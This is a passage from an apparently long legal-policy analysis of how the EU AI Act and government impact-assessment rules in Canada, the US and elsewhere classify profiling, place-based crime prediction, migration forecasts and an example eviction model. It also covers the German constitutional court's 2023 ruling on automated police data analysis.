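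The provider has to classify the system before anyone uses it, when nobody can know how carefully staff will review its output in a busy month. The classification therefore treats a reviewer who spends two hours on each household the same as one who spends two minutes, even though the difference affects how many errors reach tenants.

### How profiling removes the exemption

Even a system that meets one of the four conditions is always high-risk if it matches an Annex III use and profiles natural persons. The European Commission divides the GDPR's definition of profiling into three elements, all of which must be present:

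- The processing is automated.
- It uses personal data.
- Its objective is to evaluate personal aspects of a natural person.

AI systems always meet the first element, so the provider needs to check only the other two. Evaluation means prediction, assessment or judgement. Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. The draft also gives the example of a customs system that uses container numbers, routes and payment methods to estimate whether goods break import rules. This is not profiling because the system assesses consignments, not people.

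A system can profile someone other than the person the decision concerns. The draft describes a recruitment tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions, which might meet the condition on patterns. But the tool also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it profiles them and the provider loses the exemption. A municipality that wants to check its benefit decisions for consistency would be wise to compare the decisions without rating the caseworkers who made them.

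It is easy to conclude from this rule that all profiling is high-risk, but the rule only takes away the filter. It does not bring a system into Annex III in the first place. The difference shows in the eviction example, where the likely results are:

| System | Matches an Annex III use? | Profiles people? | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household scores that choose who is offered rent money | Yes, point 5(a) | Yes | High-risk |
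| Software that finds missing pages in applications for rent money | Arguably, as part of assessing eligibility | No | Exempt through the filter |
| Household scores added up to divide a fund among wards | Probably not | Yes | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts for wards, built only from ward statistics, to divide the same fund | No | No | Not high-risk |

In the third row, the city can run sensitive records on every tenant through a model and remain outside the AI Act's high-risk tier, provided it uses only the totals. The GDPR still regulates what it does with the records.

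### What an exempt provider must document and register

A provider that relies on the filter avoids the main duties for high-risk systems, and so do the organisations that use its system. Two duties remain under Article 6(4). Before release, the provider must document its assessment and register the system in the EU database. According to the European Commission, the assessment should:

- describe the intended purpose;
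- explain why the system matches an Annex III use;
- name the filter condition that applies and say why;
- explain why the system does not profile anyone.

No authority approves the assessment in advance. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can ask to see it at any time. The authority can also re-examine the system's classification, require corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

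The 2026 amendments kept the duty to register but shortened the entry. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal title of the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted the short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available. The provider must still state which condition it relies on, so someone who looks up a system can learn that the provider considers it preparatory, but no longer why. An authority can still demand the full reasoning from the provider's files, but a tenants' association cannot. The summary would have helped the association more than any other part of the entry to spot a weak claim.

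The provider of a system outside Annex III doesn't have to write an assessment or register the system. Oddly, this means that the software that finds missing pages in rent applications must appear in an EU database, while the model that divides €1.4 million among wards need not. A resident who wanted to know whether such a model existed would have to find out another way, perhaps through a freedom-of-information request.

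A few rules apply to all AI systems. The European Parliament and Council now require every provider and deployer to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI. They also added Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers of systems outside the high-risk tier use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. This is allowed only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards, including deleting the data afterwards. The city could use such data to test whether its ward totals leave one ethnic group short of money, though Article 4a explicitly does not require it to.

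### The timetable and the status of the guidelines

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when supporting measures were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

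Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

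The amendments did not change the filter, the rule on profiling or the list of uses in Annex III, so the home-care, insurance and emergency systems would fall in the same classes as before. The Regulation did not postpone Article 49, which contains the duty to register exempt systems. But a provider can rely on the filter only once Article 6 applies to its system, so in practice this duty should also begin on 2 December 2027.

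The European Parliament and Council allow a provider to keep supplying a high-risk system without meeting the new rules if it lawfully put at least one unit of the same type and model on the market before those rules apply. This exemption lasts until the provider significantly changes the design. A health insurer could keep buying an old pricing model well after 2027, but a municipality could not use an old home-care model indefinitely, because public authorities face a 2030 deadline.

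The Commission also missed its original deadline of February 2026 for the guidelines (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The consultation was due to close on 23 June, according to a May summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026). *AI Act*, a timeline by another law firm, Arendt, gives 23 July, perhaps because the Commission extended the consultation. The Commission is also taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a related template for fundamental rights impact assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

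The Commission did not appear to have published a final version of the classification guidelines by early December 2026, and it may still change the draft's examples. At least one passage needs correcting, because the draft gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for treating an Annex III system as already on the market, and the Regulation has since moved that date to 2 December 2027. A provider that has to classify a system now can rely more safely on the wording of Annex III than on any single example in the draft.

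## Predictions about places and migration flows under the EU AI Act

Police can use AI to predict who will commit a burglary or where burglaries will happen. The AI Act bans some predictions about people and classifies many others as high-risk. It mostly leaves *place-based prediction*, which forecasts where and when crime is likely, in the lowest risk tier. The Act makes a similar distinction in border control, where a system that flags a named traveller as a risk is high-risk but a forecast of next month's arrivals is not.

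### The ban on predicting a person's crimes

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the Act has prohibited selling or using an AI system to predict whether a natural person will commit a criminal offence, if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on an assessment of the person's personality traits and characteristics. According to recital 42, authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour. The recital's examples of characteristics include nationality, number of children, level of debt, type of car and place of residence.

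The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Usually this means the police already have a reasonable suspicion. A system can also fall outside the ban if it uses other information, but that information must be real, substantial and meaningful, so adding a token variable would not be enough.

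For example, the Commission assumes that the ban covers a system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban does not cover a system that helps an official decide on a prisoner's early release, if the official is assessing past offences and conduct in custody. That system would be high-risk under point 6(d) of Annex III.

A group profile can also lead to a breach. If a system builds a profile of typical gang members from past cases and then applies it to a particular teenager, the European Commission regards that as profiling the teenager.

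A tool that falls outside the ban may still work poorly. The Commission's guidelines cite OxRec, which the Dutch probation service used to predict reoffending, as an example of technology that can help authorities with scarce resources. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that an investigation found OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The service had been using OxRec about 44,000 times a year, and the justice ministry told the service to adjust the tool or stop using it.

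### When a crime map becomes a prediction about a person

In section 5.3.1 of its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission reasons that the ban does not cover place-based prediction because such a system does not, in principle, assess a specific individual. One of its examples is software that scores areas of a city by their risk of burglary or knife crime to help police decide where to patrol. Another is a customs tool that uses known trafficking routes to predict where officers will find drugs.

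The Commission accepts that the line between predictions about places and predictions about people is not always clear. If a system uses a location's risk score as one element in profiling a person, the Commission treats the system as person-based, and Article 5(1)(d) in principle covers it. This fits recital 42, which lists place of residence among a person's characteristics. Whether the system is unlawful then depends on what else the assessment is based on.

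Suppose a police force has software that forecasts burglaries street by street. The same forecast could end up in three different classes:

| Use of the forecast | Likely class |
|---|---|
| Choosing which streets to patrol | Neither banned nor high-risk |
| Helping detectives assess a suspect against whom they already have evidence | High-risk |
| Scoring residents as likely burglars from their street and other personal characteristics | Banned |

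The middle row resembles a case in the guidelines. Police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they took part in dark-web chats about buying weapons. An AI system then combines place-based predictions with number-plate records of the suspects' vehicles. The ban does not apply, because the suspicion is based on facts about what the two people did.

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that a system that does not meet all the ban's conditions will still be high-risk. This is true of the detectives' system but not of the patrol forecast, which neither the ban nor the high-risk rule covers.

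The Act also does little to regulate an officer who applies a prediction about a place to a person without using software. If a constable stops a young man only because he is on a street marked red on the map, Article 5(1)(d) doesn't apply on its wording, because the system has assessed only the street. The young man would have to rely on police law and the rules against discrimination.

### Policing in the draft classification guidelines

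A system outside the ban can still be high-risk if it matches one of the five police uses in point 6 of Annex III. Three of them involve assessing people: estimating their risk of becoming a victim of crime, estimating their risk of offending, and profiling them during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crime. In its 2026 draft, the European Commission states that none of these covers the analysis or mapping of locations.

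The draft gives the example of a police authority that uses an AI system to set a terrorism threat level for a district of government buildings. The system uses intelligence reports, recent incidents and political developments, and might rate the threat "moderate" or "substantial". The level applies to everyone in the district and does not single anyone out as a suspect or victim, so the system is not high-risk. The draft reaches the same conclusion about forecasts of burglary risk in a neighbourhood, and about "criminality scores" that rate whole neighbourhoods, provided the software does not profile individuals.

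The list of high-risk systems does not include systems that use geography and crowd density to predict where trouble may break out at a concert, or video software that predicts a stampede. But if the software tries to recognise anger in people's faces, it becomes high-risk as an emotion recognition system under point 1(c).

Software that spots unusual movements is harder to classify. The Commission's draft excludes from the list a system that detects running, raised arms or a fighting stance in a video feed without identifying anyone. But the 2025 guidelines count it as profiling when a system classifies behaviour in a crowd as a sign that someone is preparing a crime. That system is not banned, because it responds to actual behaviour and a human reviews the result, but it would probably be high-risk if the police used it. The two systems might analyse the same video. They differ in whether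 the output describes a movement or evaluates the person making it, so a developer could turn the first into the second by changing an alert from "man running" to "likely attacker".

The Commission also assumes too quickly that group-level analysis involves no personal data. It says there is no profiling if a system analyses data at group level, "and thus no personal data is processed". But a police force that scored every resident from police records and showed its officers only the neighbourhood average would still be profiling, like the city that adds up its household scores.

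A police force that scores a housing estate using its residents' convictions could not safely rely on the Commission's example of neighbourhood scores, since that example assumes no profiling. The force might argue that point 6(e) covers profiling to detect, investigate or prosecute crime but does not mention preventing it, which is the usual aim of a patrol. But point 6(d) includes assessing the "past criminal behaviour of natural persons or groups", and the estate's score looks very much like such an assessment. The Commission says point 6(d) concerns people, not geospatial predictions. This is convincing for a forecast based on the times and places of burglaries, but much less so for one based on who lives on the estate.

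### Migration forecasts and traveller flags

Point 7(b) of Annex III covers systems that assess a risk posed by a natural person who intends to enter, or has entered, an EU country. The risk may concern security, irregular migration or health. The European Commission's main test is whether the system is meant to produce a score, category or flag for an individual that can influence a decision on entry, stay, detention or return. Systems that sum, average or group data to forecast migration flows or plan staffing are outside point 7(b), as long as nobody links the results to identified individuals.

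Suppose a border agency expects 4,000 arrivals at a port each month, and its model forecasts 6,000 for August. If the agency sends 30 more officers, the model is not high-risk. If a model picks out 200 of the 6,000 travellers by name for extra checks, it is. The draft contains several contrasts of this kind:

| Outside point 7(b) | Inside point 7(b) |
|---|---|
| Detecting trends in migration and anticipating flows | Scoring a traveller from personal history, travel patterns and watch-list matches |
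| Flagging stolen vehicles at a crossing | Alerting guards that a named traveller's journey took suspiciously long |
| Estimating the health risk of an incoming group and treating everyone in it alike | Flagging a person for medical checks from biometric readings and recent travel |

A system in the right-hand column usually profiles the traveller, so its provider cannot use the filter. This also applies when the flag is based on a group indicator, as when an agency applies a route's overstay rate to a named passenger.

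The Commission warns that aggregate statistics may still be personal data if they cover very small groups or if someone can link them with other data. For example, if a table shows one Peruvian woman in her sixties on Tuesday's ferry, anyone with the passenger list can identify her.

The purpose of a forecast has little effect on whether point 7(b) covers it. An agency could use a prediction of sea crossings to send rescue boats, open more beds in a reception centre, or place patrols where they will turn people back. These uses have very different consequences for the people at sea, but point 7(b) covers none of them if the forecast concerns only numbers and routes.

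### A quarantined flight and a flagged car

The draft includes two cases where a system assesses a group or an object, but its output leads directly to a measure against particular people.

In one example, a model uses country of origin, route characteristics and current disease data to flag an incoming group as a health risk, and the authorities then test or quarantine everyone on the flight. The European Commission places this system outside point 7(b) because the system does not assess the risk posed by an identifiable person and all members of the group get the same treatment. If the model uses personal data to estimate the group's risk, the GDPR applies, but the system still falls outside point 7(b).

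Suppose the flight has 180 passengers and the model estimates that 5% are infected. A quarantine would then confine about nine infected people and 171 healthy ones. The airline has everyone's name, and ten days in a quarantine hotel is a serious loss of liberty for each of them. Even so, the Commission's reading fits the wording, because the authority decides about the flight and doesn't sort the people on it. Similarly, a school that sends a whole year group to extra lessons doesn't choose among pupils.

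Treating passengers on one flight alike does not guarantee fair treatment between flights, though. If the model tends to flag routes from a few countries, most of the people in quarantine may share a nationality. An error in the disease data for one of those countries would affect all passengers on its flagged routes, and the AI Act would not require anyone to test for it. A model that triggers a quick swab at the gate also falls in the same risk class as one that triggers ten days of confinement, although confinement calls for far better evidence.

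The risk class changes if the authority intends the system to choose among the passengers. A model that releases those whose age and travel history suggest a low risk would be assessing individuals.

In the other case, a system reads number plates and flags vehicles whose journey between two points took unusually long. Guards send the flagged vehicles to a separate lane for a technical inspection. The Commission considers this vehicle-level logistics, provided nobody frames or uses the output as an indicator of personal risk. The Commission says the output does not become an assessment of a person if the guards then check the passengers as a standard consequence of the stop.

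This is less convincing. The system in the table above that flags a traveller whose journey took suspiciously long can use the same plate readings and travel times, and it can lead to the same people showing their documents in the same lane. It is high-risk because its alert mentions the traveller. The draft's distinction therefore gives a provider a strong reason to write "vehicle" in the alert and leave the document checks to the guards' routine.

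It is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's broader view that a provider can't avoid high-risk classification by leaving a feasible and foreseeable high-risk use out of its documents. If guards check every passenger in every flagged car, the provider can easily foresee that.

A better test is whether the flag would still be useful if the guards never checked the passengers. A stolen-car alert would be, because the guards recover the car, and so would an alert about a lorry with overheating brakes. But if a long journey matters only because the driver may have stopped to pick up people, the flag is useful only as a guess about who is inside. If the car holds one person, the flag comes close to being a flag on that person.

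### What the legislators added and dropped

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal classified several police uses of AI as high-risk, including "crime analytics regarding natural persons", but did not ban crime prediction. This term meant software that lets police search large and complex data sets to "identify unknown patterns or discover hidden relationships in the data". The proposal's migration entries covered risk assessments of individuals but not forecasts of migration flows.

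Members of the European Parliament wanted stricter rules. On 14 June 2023 they adopted their position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It included a ban on predictive policing, which Fair Trials described as the first of its kind in Europe in *EU Parliament votes for landmark ban on “discriminatory and unjust” predictive policing*. Even this ban grew out of a committee draft about people. In the leaked version that Fair Trials saw, the committees wanted to outlaw "individualised risk assessments", a phrase that does not naturally cover predictions about places, such as crime maps.

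The European Parliament's (2023) position would have classified forecasts of migration trends and border crossings as high-risk. Parliament also added "societal or economic harm" to a recital on the harm AI can cause. That wording describes damage to a neighbourhood better than the original, which referred only to material or immaterial harm.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, wanted looser rules for the police. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* reproduces the text they presented during the final talks in December 2023. Their version of the ban applied only when police placed a person under criminal investigation solely because of an AI prediction, without reasonable suspicion or a meaningful human assessment. They also proposed deleting the entry on crime analytics. The document marks the deletion of an entry on detecting deepfakes as agreed by both sides,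 but the deletion of crime analytics only as a Council proposal, so Parliament had probably not accepted it by then. The document's migration list contains no entry for forecasts.

The final ban is broader than the one in the Council's text because it covers the risk assessment itself, not just an investigation that follows from it. The governments prevailed on the other two points, so the Act has no high-risk entry for crime analytics or migration forecasts.

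The 2021 entry on crime analytics concerned natural persons, so it did not clearly cover ordinary crime maps. Its deletion matters more for systems that search records about people without naming a suspect. The European Commission's draft gives the example of software that compares police reports and case files to find crimes that the same offender may have committed. The software uses descriptions of suspects and victims, their clothing and vehicles, and socio-demographic indicators. It also forecasts likely future offences, though not for a particular individual. The 2021 entry would very likely have covered this software, but the Commission now places it outside the high-risk profiling entry.

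### Whether the Act should cover crime maps

Civil-society groups had asked for much wider rules. In March 2022, a joint appeal in Statewatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI* urged the EU to ban predictive and profiling systems throughout policing and criminal justice. Its signatories wanted negotiators to consider group rights and the consequences for democratic society as well as individual rights. After Parliament's vote in 2023, a statement in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* called for a further ban on predictive analytics used to curtail migration.

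Fair Trials' *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems* criticises the final deal for leaving geographic systems out of the ban. The group says police forces across Europe use these systems widely, despite evidence that they reinforce racism and discrimination in policing.

The usual explanation is a feedback loop. Suppose an eastern and a western district each have 100 drug-dealing offences a month. Police patrol the east more heavily and record 40 offences there, against 20 in the west. A model trained on those records will rate the east twice as dangerous. If the police then move patrols from west to east, they will record even more offences in the east the next month, and the forecast will seem correct.

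People in the east then face more stops and more arrests for conduct that goes unnoticed in the west, even though no system has scored them individually. If the districts differ in ethnic make-up, a map that contains no data on ethnicity can still direct most of the extra stops at one group. The strength of the feedback loop depends on the crime, because patrols find much of the drug dealing that police record, whereas victims usually report burglaries wherever they live. Audits therefore have to measure the effect for each kind of map.

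The case for leaving crime maps out of the ban is quite strong. Article 5(1)(d) protects people from being treated as likely criminals because of who they are, and a forecast for a street does not identify anyone as a likely criminal. Police also have to decide where to patrol, and without a model they would rely on last year's figures or a commander's hunch, which can carry the same bias and are harder to test. The European Commission mentions that forces with few resources can gain efficiency, although it warns in the same passage that historical crime data can perpetuate or reinforce bias. A ban broad enough to cover every geographic system might also cover the sensors that locate gunshots.

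These arguments are much weaker as reasons for leaving crime maps off the *high-risk list*. High-risk classification would let police keep using a forecast but require its provider to test and document it. Those duties would suit the case of the two districts, because the problem there is in the data and someone could look for it before the first patrol. Other laws continue to apply, as the Commission argues, but a resident who wants to bring a discrimination claim first has to know that the map exists and have some evidence of what it does.

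Listing crime maps would not help that resident much in finding out, because police systems go into the part of the EU database that the public can't see, an exemption Fair Trials also criticises. The main benefit would be that a provider would have to test its forecasts and a supervisory authority could check the results.

### The German court's conditions for place-only analysis

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) took another approach to the same distinction in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023* (2023), which concerned police laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. Both laws allowed officers to link police databases and search them automatically for signs of future crime.

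Hesse ran its system on software from the American company Palantir. About 2,100 people had access to it and used it in around 14,000 cases a year. In 12,000 of those, the police were trying to prevent offences before any specific danger had arisen. The court examined their power to use the system for this purpose. The data included records on witnesses, victims and people involved in traffic accidents. Hamburg had not yet used its law.

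The court held that automated analysis interferes with the right to informational self-determination of everyone whose personal data it uses. This right, which the court derives from the German constitution, gives people a say over how others use information about them. The severity of the interference depends mainly on the amount and kind of data and on the methods the law allows. The interference is especially serious when a machine evaluates how dangerous a particular person is. The court considers it generally less serious when the analysis aims only to identify "dangerous or sensitive locations".

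The difference affects when police may act. For serious interferences, the law must require an identifiable danger to something especially important, such as a person's life or the security of the state. For less serious ones, either an identifiable danger or an especially important interest can be enough. If an analysis targets only locations from the outset and generates no personal information, the police may need only to respect *purpose limitation*. In its basic form, this means that the authority that collected the data uses them only for the same task and to protect the same legal interests, and a new purpose needs its own legal basis.

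The court attached conditions to this lighter treatment. Parliament must write the restriction to locations into the statute, and a police force's promise to use its software only for maps is not enough. The law must also provide for transparency, legal protection and oversight in every case. Police must always have some grounds for running personal data through an automated analysis to prevent crime.

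The Bundesverfassungsgericht also requires a legislature to exclude self-learning systems explicitly if it wants to allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger. This could affect many modern crime maps. Read literally, the requirement rules out a machine-learning forecast built on personal data, even if the forecast shows only streets. A forecast that uses no personal data would not interfere with the right to informational self-determination.

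The Hesse and Hamburg laws failed because they put almost no limits on data or methods, and the court judged them by what they permitted, not by how officers used them. It struck down the Hamburg power and allowed Hesse to keep using its own, under strict conditions, until 30 September 2023 at the latest. Neither law was restricted to locations, so the court's remarks on maps are general guidance, not a ruling on a place-based system.

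The German court and the AI Act both treat predictions about places more leniently than predictions about people. Under the Act, a street forecast can stay in the lowest tier even if its developer used thousands of witness statements to build it. The court, however, first considers those witnesses, whose rights are affected as soon as the police process their data. It also asks whether the analysis generates personal information, so a "location" consisting of one family's house would be unlikely to qualify for the lighter rules.

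## Where government impact assessments draw the line

An agency usually has to write an impact assessment only if the system meets a scope test, and governments word these tests differently. Canada's rules would require an assessment for the city's list of households but almost certainly not for its ward budget. The current American rules might require one for the ward budget too.

Neither country's rules bind a city, so to compare the rules, suppose a national housing department runs the same eviction model for the same two purposes.

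### Canada: decisions about clients

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software and statistical models that departments rely on for "an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client". An administrative decision is one that an authorised official makes under a statutory or Crown power and that affects "legal rights, privileges or interests". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, last updated in June 2025, defines clients as individuals or businesses.

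The scope is otherwise wide. It includes regressions and rule-based software as well as AI, so a rule like this could have covered England's 2020 exam model, which Ofqual said used no AI. It also includes systems that contribute at any stage, even if they only summarise an applicant's file for the officer who makes the final decision. It excludes plain calculations and criteria that the law fixes exactly, such as a minimum age of 18.

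The words "administrative" and "client" limit the directive's scope. The Government of Canada explains that the directive does not apply to non-administrative decisions, which do not directly affect the rights, interests or privileges of clients. It gives systems that support policy decisions as an example of what is out of scope, and suggests that departments consider complying voluntarily for these.

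Dividing a fund among wards looks like a policy decision, because the department has not ruled on anyone's application. But a lawyer for the southern tenants could argue that the directive applies. The definition requires only that a decision affect interests, and tenants' interests suffer when their ward loses €222,000 of help with evictions. The word "directly" comes from the guide, not the definition. I doubt the argument would get far in practice, because departments use the guide to decide whether to start an assessment.

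The model could also fall under the directive because it scores every household, and the guide lists generating a score about a client among the activities the directive covers. But the score must relate to an administrative decision, so a department that uses only the ward totals could again answer that it makes no such decision.

Revisions have widened the directive without changing this limit. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended it to internal services such as hiring and security screening. The government's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), reworded the scope clause and added an exclusion for research but kept the phrase "about a client", which also appears in the 2025 guide.

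The limit exists because the directive applies administrative law, which gives a person affected by a decision the right to fair treatment, an explanation and a way to challenge the result. Those protections, like the AI Act's duty to inform people, do not transfer easily to a budget, but bias testing and publication would.

### The United States: from "a specific individual" to "high-impact"

In March 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), to federal agencies. The memorandum covered the risks from any reliance on AI outputs to inform or carry out agency decisions, but its strictest duties applied only to AI that affected rights or safety.

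The rights test was much narrower than that opening. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes it as covering AI whose output is a principal basis for "a decision or action concerning a specific individual or entity". The decision also had to have a legal or similarly significant effect on the same individual or entity. A list of a hundred households would meet this test, but a division among wards probably would not, because a ward is not an individual and, in most cities, is not a legal entity either.

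The word "entity" could have covered some allocations, though. Federal money often goes to state governments or local housing authorities, each of which is a specific entity. A model that set their shares might have met the test, even though the same model would not have met it if used to divide money among neighbourhoods.

In April 2025 the new administration replaced the two categories with one, "high-impact" AI, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Under memorandum M-25-21, OMB treats AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six interests. Three belong to an individual or entity: civil rights and privacy, access to programmes such as housing and education, and access to critical government services. The others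 are human health and safety, critical infrastructure or public safety, and strategic assets.

The new definition in the rights test omits the phrase "concerning a specific individual," so an agency now looks at whom a decision affects rather than what the decision is about. The ward budget is about wards, but it can significantly affect a tenant's access to housing help. Read literally, the new definition covers the budget if the model's totals determine how the money is divided among wards.

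OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. For law enforcement, it lists "forecast of crime" separately from risk assessments about individuals. A burglary map that a federal agency relied on would therefore be presumed high-impact, whereas the AI Act mostly leaves such maps in its lowest tier. The list also includes emergency services and the allocation of care in public insurance. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing, and the memorandum does not bind the local forces that do most American policing.

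### How far human review changes the American answer

Classification under M-25-21 depends on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for the decision. The most detailed official interpretation of that phrase so far is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a 27 August memorandum from the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring policy.

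According to Kupor, using AI to evaluate a hiring programme as a whole, for example by measuring the average time to fill a post, is generally not high-impact. This kind of analysis describes hiring that has already happened, and no individual's application depends on it. If an agency later uses the result in a decision about an identifiable person, that is "a distinct use of AI that requires its own assessment".

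This doesn't settle the question of the ward budget, because the hiring analyses cover decisions that officials have already made, while the ward totals determine how much money tenants can draw on next year. A closer comparison would be a model that decided which regional offices could recruit. The memorandum also gives the personnel office's views rather than official determinations by OMB, and M-25-21 takes precedence if the two conflict.

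The American approach to human review is quite different from that of the European Commission, which holds that a reviewer does not change a system's class. Kupor reasons that if an official independently examines the evidence and reaches a conclusion, the official's judgement, and generally not the AI output, justifies the decision. Even a tool that ranks job candidates can then stay out of the high-impact category, but the agency must treat it as high-impact if officials merely ratify its results.

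For the ward budget, a committee that approved the model's spreadsheet in five minutes would be ratifying it, while one that compared the totals with shelter admissions and rent arrears, and could explain its split without the model, would have a better claim to be deciding for itself. Unlike the European test, this one takes into account how officials actually work. But it also lets an agency lower the class of its own system by describing a careful review process, and people outside the agency will struggle to check whether staff follow it. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each such determination, which helps a little.

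An agency with a high-impact system must test it before use, complete an impact assessment, monitor the results and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. OMB gave agencies 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document these practices. If a system doesn't comply and has no waiver, the agency must stop using it.

### New Zealand, New South Wales and the United Kingdom

Other governments have tried to separate systems that act from systems that inform. New Zealand's 2018 review of government algorithms focused on *operational algorithms*, which produce or materially inform decisions with significant effects on individuals or groups. It treated algorithms for policy development and research separately. Under this division, a study of why evictions happen is research, while a model that sets ward budgets is operational because the definition includes effects on groups.

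New Zealand's 2020 Algorithm Charter, which government agencies sign voluntarily, grades uses of algorithms by the likelihood and impact of unintended harm. Impact can be high because the effects are severe or widespread, so a modest loss can count as high impact if it affects many people.

The Australian state of New South Wales distinguishes operational from non-operational AI in its assessment framework. Operational systems have a real-world effect, by acting or by prompting a person to act, and often use live data. Non-operational systems mostly analyse historical data. The framework treats them as typically lower-risk, but warns agencies to take care where the analysis may influence important policy.

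The ward budget fits neither description well. It uses old court records and is prepared once a year, like an analysis, but it moves €1.4 million. Its effect on tenants seems a better guide to classifying it than the age of its data.

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central government departments in 2024, requires them to publish a record of a tool but not to assess it beforehand. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect and tools that interact directly with the public. Since a public effect can fall on a group, a department that used a tool to divide a fund would probably have to publish a record.

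| Rule | Decisive test | Household list | Ward budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Administrative decision or related assessment "about a client" | Covered | Probably not covered |
| US, M-24-10 (rights test) | Decision "concerning a specific individual or entity" | Covered | Probably not covered |
| US, M-25-21 | Significant effect on a person's access to programmes, or on health or safety | Covered, unless officials decide independently | Arguably covered |
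| New Zealand | Significant effect on individuals or groups | Covered | Covered if the model materially informs the split |
| New South Wales | Real-world effect, often with live data | Operational | Unclear |
| United Kingdom | Significant influence on a decision with public effect | Covered | Probably covered |

### How Canada scores a system

A Canadian department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment for each system in scope. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, is an online questionnaire with 106 scored questions. The department fills it in at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and publishes the final results.

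The first step is to answer 65 questions about risk, in six areas:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Public scrutiny, disadvantaged groups served |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who built it, what it can do |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether staff can explain it, whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of service, such as social assistance |
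| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and money; whether they can be reversed |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, sources, security |

The points add up to the *raw impact score*, which can reach 169. Impact and data together account for 107 of those points, or 63%.

The second step is to answer 41 questions about safeguards. Consultations can earn up to 10 points, and measures such as audit trails, privacy protection and a way to challenge decisions can earn up to 67. The total, at most 77, is the *mitigation score*.

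The third step combines the two. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the impact level:

| Level | Impact | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
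| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Suppose a system has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it in Level III. With 62 points for safeguards, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II. With 61 points, it stays in Level III. Under the 2023 version of the directive, a human has to make the final decision at Level III, and the department's most senior official has to approve the system. Neither requirement applies at Level II, so a single answer about safeguards can remove both.

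Scores from different years are hard to compare. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and a maximum of 126. A raw score of 30 was 24% of that maximum but is 18% of the current one.

A more serious weakness is that the instructions require assessors who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never looked for a harm can therefore get a lower score than one that looked and found it. The assessors also work for the department that wants the system. The World Privacy Forum (2024) notes that Canada's process shares this reliance on self-assessment with tools in Dubai and Ghana.

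### The two uses of the eviction model in the Canadian assessment

The biggest difference between the two uses is whether the department must complete the assessment at all. The household list is in scope because each offer or refusal of rent money is an administrative decision about a client. The ward budget is probably out of scope.

If it takes up the government's suggestion and assesses the ward budget anyway, it would answer the questions worded in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). That document doesn't give the points for individual answers, but it shows where the two uses would differ.

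Most answers about the project, the system and the algorithm would be the same, since both uses rely on one model. Those areas carry up to 54 points. Many answers about data would match too, because the ward totals start from the same household records. The main differences would be these:

| Question | Household list | Ward budget |
|---|---|---|
| Does the decision concern social assistance, such as housing benefits? | Yes | Arguably, though it settles nobody's claim |
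| Does the process use people's personal information in decisions that affect them? | Yes | Unclear, as it uses their records to decide about their ward |
| How much could the decision affect the economic interests of individuals? | A lot, for a family that needs rent money | Easy to mark as little |
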